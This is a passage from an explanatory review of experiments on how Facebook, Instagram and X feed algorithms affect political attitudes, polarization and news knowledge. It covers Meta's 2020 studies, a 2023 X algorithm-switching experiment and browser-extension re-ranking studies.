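| Net votes for Trump, from −1 (all Biden) to +1 (all Trump) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | Not significant (−0.012 to 0.034) |

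None of these results was significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for testing many outcomes. They also ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations on issue polarization and on whether people thought the election was legitimate.

Both estimates for affective polarization are in the direction critics of social media would expect. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so 0.03 SD is about a year and a half of growth. The data are compatible with an effect of that size, which would be worthwhile for five weeks off Facebook, but also with almost no effect.

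In an experiment before the 2018 midterm elections, deactivating Facebook had significantly reduced issue polarization, by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook made less difference in 2020 because people were hearing so much about politics from other sources. The two surveys also covered different issues.

The sixth experiment, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), reduced what people saw from repeat posters of misinformation by about 70 percent. There were no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content. Most participants, though, had been seeing little of it. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, points out in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy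 social media is rare* (2026) that the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

### What did change

The clearest exceptions were in what people knew. Participants whose feeds had no reshares knew less about current events, though Guess and colleagues aren't sure this would hold for all users. Most political news on Facebook reaches people through reshares, and more of it comes from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones, so removing reshares removes a lot of good information along with the bad.

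Deactivating Facebook had a similar effect, lowering knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD, nearly a fifth of the gap between people with and without college degrees. For example, people who had left Facebook were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were also less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, though the overall improvement in spotting false claims, 0.042 SD, wasn't significant after correction. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports similar results on news knowledge from a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election.

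These are changes in information, which the forum questioner wanted to distinguish from changes in what people want. Someone can lose track of the news for six weeks without changing their political views.

Political participation fell too, by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram. Most of the drop was in posting about politics and signing petitions online, which is partly expected because people without a Facebook account can't post there. Turnout barely changed, and Allcott and colleagues could rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

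One change, reduced use of the apps, outlasted the treatment. After Meta reactivated the accounts and the payments stopped, people who had been off Facebook for six weeks spent 23 percent less time on it than the comparison group did. For Instagram, the difference was 15 percent. They were still less likely to open the apps at the end of December, nearly two months later.

Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to durable preference change. Both groups could open the same app, but one chose to do so less often. Those users may have lost the habit or found that they didn't miss Facebook much. The ranking system may also have contributed by serving them a worse feed, since it had gone six weeks without fresh data on them. The change was in their appetite for the platform rather than their political taste. A survey in December found no significant effects on affective polarization,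 views of Trump or the perceived legitimacy of the election.

Allcott and colleagues' main survey, which ran from November 4 to 18, also began only once Meta was restoring the accounts, so they measured attitudes twice after the treatment had ended. Nyhan and colleagues took all their attitude measurements while the altered feeds were still running. If they had found an effect, they couldn't have known whether it would last.

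### The emergency measures

Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues' report on the chronological feed didn't mention them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the omission matters because the experiment used the normal feed as its comparison, and the changes altered that feed partway through.

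Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent from November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021. Part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed may therefore have come from measures that Meta later withdrew. The journal Science published this criticism as a letter, with an editorial accepting that the measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes The Wall Street Journal.

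The chronological feed had 1.69 times as much untrustworthy content as the comparison feed. If the measures cut the comparison feed's share by 24 percent for the entire experiment, the chronological feed would have had about 28 percent more untrustworthy content than an ordinary feed (1.69 × 0.76 ≈ 1.28), instead of 69 percent more. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measured drop covers only a little over half of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also think a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case the ratio would be even lower.

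The objection is strong against the finding about exposure but weaker against the findings about attitudes. The best reply on attitudes comes from the deactivation experiment. Meta turned those accounts back on just after election day, when the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured was only beginning. Being on Facebook rather than off it for the five weeks before the drop made no significant difference to polarization.

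This reply is incomplete because Meta had already taken some protective steps in the months before the election, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. They add that although academics register their study plans in advance, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could make its feed look better during the study. They don't claim that Meta did this.

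### The groups people had already joined

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021, objected to the timing of the chronological-feed experiment. She told The Washington Post that by fall 2020, thousands of users had already joined enormous groups that would have flooded a chronological feed with problematic posts.

This is the changed-follows explanation of Dana's viewing. If Facebook's algorithm had steered people into those groups in earlier years, switching it off would leave the memberships in place and remove any limits the ranking had put on the groups' posts. The chronological feed showed more political and untrustworthy content, as you would expect if Haugen is right, but this would also happen if people had found the groups by themselves.

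Her objection applies less easily to the other experiments. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from like-minded groups regardless of when the user had joined them, and deactivating an account removes every group's posts. Neither change affected attitudes much. Her objection still leaves the possibility that the groups had already changed users' attitudes by 2020. None of the six experiments tested Facebook's suggestions of which groups to join, and those suggestions could have started the change.

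### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent hundreds of hours observing the project as its independent rapporteur. Iyer quotes Wagner as calling the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking." But Wagner also described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model for future research. He thought Meta shaped the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

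The academics did have real protection, because Meta couldn't suppress an unwelcome result and outside researchers reviewed the code that Meta's staff had written to process the data. Wagner saw at least one serious argument, in which a Meta researcher threatened to take their name off a paper about ideological segregation on Facebook because they thought its language overinterpreted the platform's effect. The team resolved the disagreement, and the researcher stayed on. Meta responded to criticism by saying that the external academics controlled the design, analysis and writing.

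Those protections work best against distorted results, and do much less to influence which experiments are run or whether anyone else can repeat them. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) compares Meta's position with that of the drug, tobacco and food industries, where academics can often produce their own data. Nobody outside Meta can change how Facebook's own system ranks a feed, so a skeptic can't run a rival experiment.

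Nothing in Wagner's account suggests that the null results are wrong, and Meta's interests don't explain why the experiments found such large effects on exposure. The more obvious risk is in how people use the results. When the first papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Wagner thought it "a little too buttoned up" to conclude that Facebook isn't a huge problem.

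### Turning an algorithm off doesn't undo it

The experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had used Facebook or Instagram for years, while the common argument about recommenders concerns what happened when those people first started using ranked feeds. The effect of removal would be equal and opposite to the effect of first exposure only if whatever the feed did to people wears off when it stops.

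Suppose years of ranked feeds have made a group of users 0.3 SD more polarized than they would otherwise be, and that the change fades once the ranking stops. If half of what remains fades each month, seven-eighths will be gone after three months, a drop of 0.26 SD that any of these studies would have detected. If half takes two years to fade, only about 8 percent will be gone after three months, a drop of 0.025 SD, which is the size of the estimates that Nyhan and colleagues reasonably report as close to zero.

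A removal experiment is good at detecting changes that depend on continued exposure, but it gets worse at detecting changes the more durable they are. Russell's argument is about durable changes. If a feed permanently shifted people's attitudes in the first year and had no effect after that, removing it later would change nothing.

Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences by age and by how long people had been on Facebook, and found none. This is weak evidence against an effect that builds up over long exposure and fades quickly, because people with more years on the platform should then have changed more when the feed changed. The comparison can't rule out a lasting effect, since that wouldn't fade in either group.

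Tucker, one of the project's leaders, acknowledged this limitation when the first papers came out, saying the findings couldn't show what the world would have been like without the previous 10 to 15 years of social media. A later experiment on X switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. Its researchers suspected that first exposure permanently changes behavior, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users, who haven't already spent years with ranked feeds. Such adults were already hard to find by 2020, when 231 million Americans used Facebook every month.

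## The 2023 experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off

Turning off a ranked feed is a poor way to detect changes in what users want that outlast it. Researchers should be able to observe such changes as they happen by turning a ranked feed on for people who haven't been using one. X had many such people in 2023 because it let users choose between a chronological "Following" tab and an algorithmic "For you" tab, which reorders posts and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow.

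Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used that choice to run an experiment without X's help. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and surveyed them in July 2023. They then paid each person $2.50 to keep to one feed for about seven weeks and answer a second survey, which 4,965 people completed.

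Before the experiment, 76 percent of these people used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. A random draw gave each person one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. About half therefore stayed where they were, while 580 people switched the algorithm on and 1,841 switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues estimate the effects with the model

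outcome = α + β₁(switched on) + β₂(switched off) + β₃(algorithmic at the start) + controls

Each term in parentheses is 1 for the people it describes and 0 for everyone else, so the model compares switchers only with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. β₁ is the effect of switching the algorithm on, β₂ is the effect of switching it off, and β₃ is the difference between users who started on different feeds when neither group switches. If the algorithm affected everyone equally and its influence wore off within seven weeks, β₂ would equal −β₁.

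### Opinions moved in one direction

Positive numbers for attitudes in this table mean more conservative answers, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of policy and news attitudes | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 SD |
| Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 point |
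| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | +0.12 SD (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD | +0.002 SD |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 SD (−0.12 to 0.01) |

None of the estimates for switching the algorithm off is statistically significant. The combined index is the best single measure, because Gauthier and colleagues built it to avoid selecting the strongest results from a long list of questions. An increase of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects are small by the usual conventions but emerged after only seven weeks.

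The priorities score runs from 0 to 1 in steps of one third, with higher scores for people who give issues such as inflation, immigration and crime a higher ranking. A rise of 4.7 points is equivalent to one person in seven moving up one step. Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2 percent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

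The effects of switching the algorithm on and off differ in size, not only in statistical significance. A calculation from the published P value puts the effect of switching it off between about −0.03 and 0.06 SD on the combined index, whereas a full reversal would have been −0.12 SD. Widmer said the team had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one so clearly one-directional.

The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. Democrats barely shifted, even though the algorithm changed their feeds more. Conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3 percent in their algorithmic ones, while for everyone else the share rose only from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. Exposure alone therefore can't predict how people change. Democrats probably shifted less because persuasion works mostly on people who are already in doubt, as Ekaterina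 Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, said in an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks*.

However, Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare the parties reliably. The pattern may not be general either. Gault (2026), *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports on a newer study which found that the algorithm affected Democrats more.

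In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, communication researcher Judith Möller says that the experiment doesn't demonstrate any fundamental change in political attitudes, and that television and newspapers also affect which issues people find important. Her interpretation seems right for the priorities question. It fits the Ukraine results less well, and Möller acknowledges that researchers have rarely observed an effect like that one.

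### From recommendations to follows

To find out what the algorithm promoted, the researchers offered participants extra money to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labeled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
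| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The biggest political change was that the algorithm cut posts from news outlets, both liberal and conservative, by more than half. The shift toward conservative posts was modest by comparison, and liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average.

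The researchers then looked at whom people followed, using the accounts of 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.17 SD (0.03 to 0.31), and more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to any of these measures.

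The algorithm boosted liberal and conservative activists about equally, but only the conservative activists gained followers. Zhuravskaya takes this as an indirect sign that right-wing content is more engaging. The new follows therefore depended on how people responded as well as on what the algorithm showed them.

Those follows could matter long after a user turns the algorithm off, because they carry over to the chronological feed. The extension had saved both feeds, so the researchers could examine the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on without asking anyone to switch back. Posts by conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in those feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60 percent.

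This is the best evidence for the follow-list mechanism, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, a relative increase of roughly 17 to 100 percent. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison includes only about 145 people.

The estimate is also surprisingly high, since the algorithm adds only about 3 points of conservative content to a typical feed. One possible reason is that a chronological feed shows everything a followed account posts, so a few activists who post all day can fill much of it.

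### A changed list or a changed mind

The follow-list mechanism matches the explanation in which Dana's subscriptions changed but she didn't. Unlike her viewing log, the X experiment also measured opinions, and those did change. But a changed follow list can keep exposing a person to the same kind of content, whether or not they would change back without it. Suppose a man switches the algorithm on, follows three conservative activists and becomes more critical of the Trump investigations. He then returns to the chronological feed and holds the same opinion a year later. The first seven weeks may have durably persuaded him, or the activists' posts may be renewing an opinion that would otherwise fade in a month.

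To separate these possibilities, researchers could switch the algorithm on for a group of people and then return them all to the chronological feed. A random half would get their original follow lists back, while the rest would keep their new follows. If opinions reverted only in the first half, the new follows were sustaining the change. If opinions didn't revert in either half, the people themselves had changed durably.

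New follows aren't very good evidence of a new taste either, since the algorithm may just have shown people activists they would have followed years earlier if they had known about them.

Whether opinions last on their own or need reinforcement may matter less in practice, because a platform that changes whom people follow can influence their opinions for a long time either way. It does matter for undoing the influence, because turning off the algorithm would leave the new follows in place.

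### Nobody switched on and then off

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that initial exposure to X's algorithm has "persistent effects" on attitudes and following behavior. They write in their abstract that people follow conservative activists because of the algorithm and keep following them after switching it off. But no group in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later switched it off. The people who switched it on were still using it at the end, and the people who switched it off had been using it since before the study began.

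The researchers also collected each follow list only once, after the second survey. People who switched off the algorithm followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who stayed on it, which suggests that they kept their existing follows. But this doesn't show that the algorithm had led them to those accounts.

Persistence is therefore an inference from two different populations. The averages in all four groups help to show how strong it is.

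| Feed before and during the experiment | People | Republican priorities score | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 626 | 37.8 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 580 | 42.5 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic throughout | 1,918 | 43.3 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 1,841 | 44.3 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

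Three of the groups look alike, and only the group that spent the whole experiment on the chronological feed differs, as the persistence theory predicts. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm had reached about the same level as its regular users, and regular users who were switched off it had not come back down.

The results in the table could have other explanations. Regular users might hold these opinions for reasons unrelated to X, so removing the algorithm would have nothing to reverse. The algorithm might affect only the kind of person who normally avoids it. Or the effect might wear off as people get used to a new feed, even with the algorithm still on, and regular users might have gone through this years ago.

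The table also gives little support to the idea that the effects accumulate over time. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article for Bocconi University, Costa asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. Many of the regular users had presumably been on the algorithmic feed for years, yet they were no more conservative on these questions than people who had just started using it. This is some evidence against a cumulative effect, though it doesn't rule one out, because the regular users may have started out more liberal.

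The experiment is better described as testing a return to the algorithm than initial exposure to it. The algorithmic feed was the default and users had to choose the chronological one, so most of the people switched to the algorithm had probably seen it before and decided against it. If brief exposure durably changes whom people follow, it should already have done so for some of them before the experiment. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the experiment doesn't show what happens to someone new to X.

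Publicity for the study presented the persistence of the effects as an observation, though it was an inference. The press release, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), says that the effects "are shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed". T-invariant went further and called the shift irreversible. In the interview, Zhuravskaya compared the effect to a ratchet, but conceded that the experiment wasn't designed to measure very long-term effects and that the team can't say how long this one lasts. Widmer was more accurate in calling the follow list a "proposed mechanism", as was Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo in describing a "persistence hypothesis" to Science Media Centre Spain.

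The theory offers a reason why switching off the algorithm did nothing in the Meta experiments, since those users kept their friends, pages and groups. Gauthier and colleagues add that deactivating an account cuts people off from everything they follow, and that deactivation experiments have found some political effects. Those effects only weakly support the theory, because the 2020 deactivation results weren't significant after correction for multiple tests.

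### The people who choose a chronological feed

Random assignment makes the comparison within each starting group fair, but it doesn't remove the differences between people who chose the chronological feed and people who kept the default. The chronological users were about a year and a half older on average, and more likely to be white (82 versus 77 percent), to have a college education (63 versus 56 percent) and to use X for serious news (73 versus 68 percent).

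Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on traits such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained. They also used these traits to predict who would have started on the chronological feed. People responded similarly whether their predicted chance was high or low, but their responses differed clearly depending on which feed they had actually used. These checks make it unlikely that age or education explains the result, but they can't account for unmeasured traits. The researchers suggest a plausible one, a desire for control, which could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to losing it.

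The split by starting feed also matters because the study would otherwise have found almost nothing. In the public part of the study's registration, Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, describes a plain comparison between people assigned to the algorithmic feed and people assigned to the chronological one. It doesn't mention analyzing them by the feed they had used before. A rough version of the plain comparison weights the two published effects by the size of each starting group:

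0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.017 SD

That is too close to zero to detect. It is negative because most people started on the algorithm, which reverses the comparison for them.

There is still a good reason to analyze the two starting groups separately, since asking people to keep using the feed they already use is not a treatment. Some of the registration is also not public and may mention the split. But the main finding comes from only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants, and it deserves somewhat less weight than a result the researchers had publicly committed to testing.

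Compliance is a smaller worry. The researchers couldn't see which feed most participants used, so they asked, and 85 percent said they had kept to the assigned one always or most of the time. They could check the participants who ran the extension, and 89 percent of those were on the assigned feed. Noncompliance usually makes an effect look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created the shift.

Möller finds it striking that people who had to change feeds dropped out more often than those who didn't, at 22.7 versus 20.9 percent. The difference isn't significant at the usual level, and Gauthier and colleagues report that their findings hold even under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out. Like the participants who switched the algorithm on, those who switched it off got an unfamiliar feed and knew they were in a study, yet their opinions didn't move. Being asked to change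 feeds therefore can't by itself explain the result, unless the two kinds of user react to it differently.

### One owner and one summer

The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump. The results could reflect his politics, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) gives that reading some support. It compared real users' feeds from before Twitter became X and found that the algorithm gave Musk's account disproportionately more exposure than the chronological feed did.

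But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favored right-wing content under previous owners. Zhuravskaya says the experiment can't distinguish deliberate intervention from ranking that promotes whatever holds attention. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, favors the second explanation. He thinks the most engaging political content on X happened to be conservative, and that the same ranking method could favor a different side in another country.

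The tilt in the feed seems to have lasted beyond that summer. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit with 1,120 automated accounts during the 2024 US election. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed left-leaning accounts over 22 percent more right-leaning content and right-leaning accounts 17 percent less left-leaning content. This supports the experiment's finding about what X promotes, but provides no evidence about users' opinions. X has rebuilt its ranking system since 2023, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* describes the newer feed as mostly run by AI trained on data that outsiders can't identify.

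Two later studies address related questions, though neither introduces people to an algorithm and then takes it away. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed makes the network of people debating on X less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no change in how individuals feel about the other party. Gauthier has registered an experiment on Instagram, *Curating your Feed* (Gauthier et al., 2026), in which some users aged 18 to 35 learn to use two of the app's tools for controlling what they see and answer a second survey about six weeks later.

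## Re-ranking feeds with browser extensions, 2024 to 2025

Moving someone from a chronological feed to a ranked one changes almost everything they see at once. The 2023 experiment on X could therefore show that the ranked feed shifted some opinions, but not which posts caused the shift. Researchers can now change one element of a live feed without the platform's help by using a browser extension, a small program that people add to Chrome or a similar browser.

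### How an extension takes over a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them. A browser extension can intercept the posts and reorder them before they appear. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to this method. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used it on X during the 2024 presidential campaign.

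*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, describes how the extension re-ranked feeds. X usually sent 35 posts at a time, five of them ads. The extension passed them to the researchers' server, where a small language model picked out the political posts in about half a second. A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then checked each political post for eight signs of hostility toward the other party or toward democracy, such as dislike of opposing partisans or support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. The server then reordered the batch and sent it back to be displayed as usual. This process made the feed take about three seconds longer to open for all participants, including the control group, whose posts came back in their original order.

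In one experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved each hostile post down the feed by its position times its hostility score times ten. A post in third place with five of the eight signs of hostility would fall 150 places. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they chose not to remove posts because of possible concerns about censorship. But the median participant saw only 94 posts a day, so a drop of 150 places was close to removal for most people.

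In a parallel experiment, the researchers added hostile posts to participants' feeds, inserting one at a random position about every 30 posts. They drew these from posts that X had recommended in the past 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning.

A commentary in Science, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, points out that real-world experiments on platform features generally need the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Browser extensions don't need it, so skeptics can run a rival experiment, which they couldn't do with Meta's experiments. The main drawback is that extensions can't re-rank feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media.

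### Ten days on X

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political and who agreed to use X every day in a browser. For the first three days the extension changed nothing, and for the next seven it re-ranked the treated groups' feeds. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) in short surveys inside the feed and in a final survey the day after the experiment ended. The table compares each treated group with its own control group, with 95 percent confidence intervals for warmth.

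| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per treated user per day | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
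| Anger in the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The final warmth results are each barely statistically significant, and such estimates tend to be too large. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74 percent said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

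Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had roughly as much effect as demoting 85. Many of the 85 were probably so far down the feed that people wouldn't have reached them anyway, whereas the added posts came from the 100 highest-scoring ones available. The effects were similar in both directions, unlike in the 2023 X experiment, where only switching the algorithm on changed opinions.

The final survey measured feelings only a day after the treatment ended, and Piccardi and colleagues say they didn't address whether the effects persist. The drop from 3.24 to 2.11 in the first column is weak evidence of fading, because the intervals overlap heavily and the second column shows almost no drop.

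They do suggest that the effects on anger and sadness were short-lived, because these appeared in the feed but not in the final survey. That inference is weak because the final survey asked how often people had felt each emotion on social media over the previous week, which was the week of the treatment. The question may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference that people reported in the moment.

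In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates of liking and sharing. They think a larger study might find a difference, but they expect it would be small.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Jonathan Stray, who had called in 2023 for experiments that alter what people see and then survey them, later led a much larger one. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 Americans to a control group or one of five alternative rankers. A browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025.

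Three of the rankers won a competition among researchers. Stray and colleagues added the other two, which Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund. Both use Jigsaw's classifiers to detect "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.

In this table, the polarization index combines feelings about each party with how comfortable people are having friends from it. A negative number means less polarization. The last three columns show changes in minutes of use per day.

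| Ranker | What it did | Polarization index | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 SD | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, threats and outrage down | −0.042 SD | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 SD | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
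| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 SD | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 SD | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | | −0.027 SD | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

The pooled fall in polarization of 0.027 SD is statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. Of the individual rankers, only Add News and the one that also demoted toxic posts had significant effects, and the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the rest.

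One measure in the index, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one, fell by 1.5 degrees. The average gap was about 40 degrees. On its own, this fall isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree effect as similar to the 2.1 degrees Piccardi and colleagues found, but it combines changes in warmth toward both parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party only. In Stray and colleagues' larger experiment, people seem to have become slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, in about equal measure, and neither change is significant by itself. If the 1.5 degrees splits evenly, warmth toward the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect Piccardi and colleagues found.

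The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's effect on polarization may differ little from what Meta's 2020 experiments found. Allcott and colleagues' estimate for leaving Facebook was 0.031 SD, almost the same size, and it lost significance only after correction for testing many outcomes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Challenge's post about its results, contrasts them with Meta's finding of no depolarization and says the difference is probably because Meta tested other algorithms.

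Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, which could fill up to 15 percent of a feed with news posts, didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. General trust in other people rose slightly. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

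Oddly, time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, about a tenth of the average there, while time spent on Facebook fell by about 7 percent. The published change across the three platforms is a drop of about 11 seconds a day, which isn't significant at the 5 percent level.

But these figures for "all five" rankers match the published figures for the two bridging rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes, even though Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X. A simple average of the five rows gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The statistical model may be the cause, because it compares people at the same number of days since their start date, and the control group's days were generally counted from September, when the bridging rankers started. The three rankers that started in October may therefore have had no one to be compared with. It is safer to claim that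 particular rankers increase time on X than that better feeds do.

### Why a bigger experiment didn't find a bigger effect

Stray and colleagues' time-use data cover about 1.6 million user-days, around 130 times as many as the ten-day experiment. Most of that difference couldn't have made the effect larger, because only more exposure per participant could do that. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise.

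The larger experiment treated people for 14 to 18 times as many days as Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but for only about three times as many hours. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, or about five hours over the treated week. In the larger experiment, people averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined, or roughly 14 to 18 hours between the start of treatment and the last survey. The median X user in this larger sample had spent 0.2 minutes a day on the platform before treatment began.

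Participants may well have used social media a lot on their phones, where their feeds stayed the same. The researchers accepted anyone who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer. If the effect is proportional to the share of a person's feed that the extension alters, someone at that minimum would show less than a third of the full effect.

The treatment was also weaker while people were using it. On X, the bridging rankers reordered the first 50 posts, moving each by about 15 places on average, but didn't add or remove any, so someone who read all 50 saw the same posts. Piccardi and colleagues could move a hostile post down by well over 100 places, which is why their participants saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts.

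Pooling the five rankers explains less. The best two had effects about 1.6 times the pooled effect, and choosing them after seeing the results exaggerates how good they are.

Attrition was severe. Of the 16,823 people who installed the extension and completed the first survey, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so attrition probably doesn't explain the result. But it made the estimate less precise, and it would have hidden a larger effect if the people most affected by the new feeds were the ones who left.

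The effect of ranking may also be limited. The best evidence is the smaller experiment, in which removing nearly all the partisan hostility from people's X feeds for a week warmed their feelings toward the other party by only two degrees. Stray and colleagues think a platform could have a larger effect by also changing its phone app and by rewarding politicians and journalists for posting less divisive material. That's plausible, but no experiment on individual users can test how creators would respond.

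The modest result may not need an explanation, because the confidence intervals in both experiments are wide enough that the underlying effects could be the same size. If it does, diluted exposure is probably the best one.

### An effect that continues and an effect that lasts

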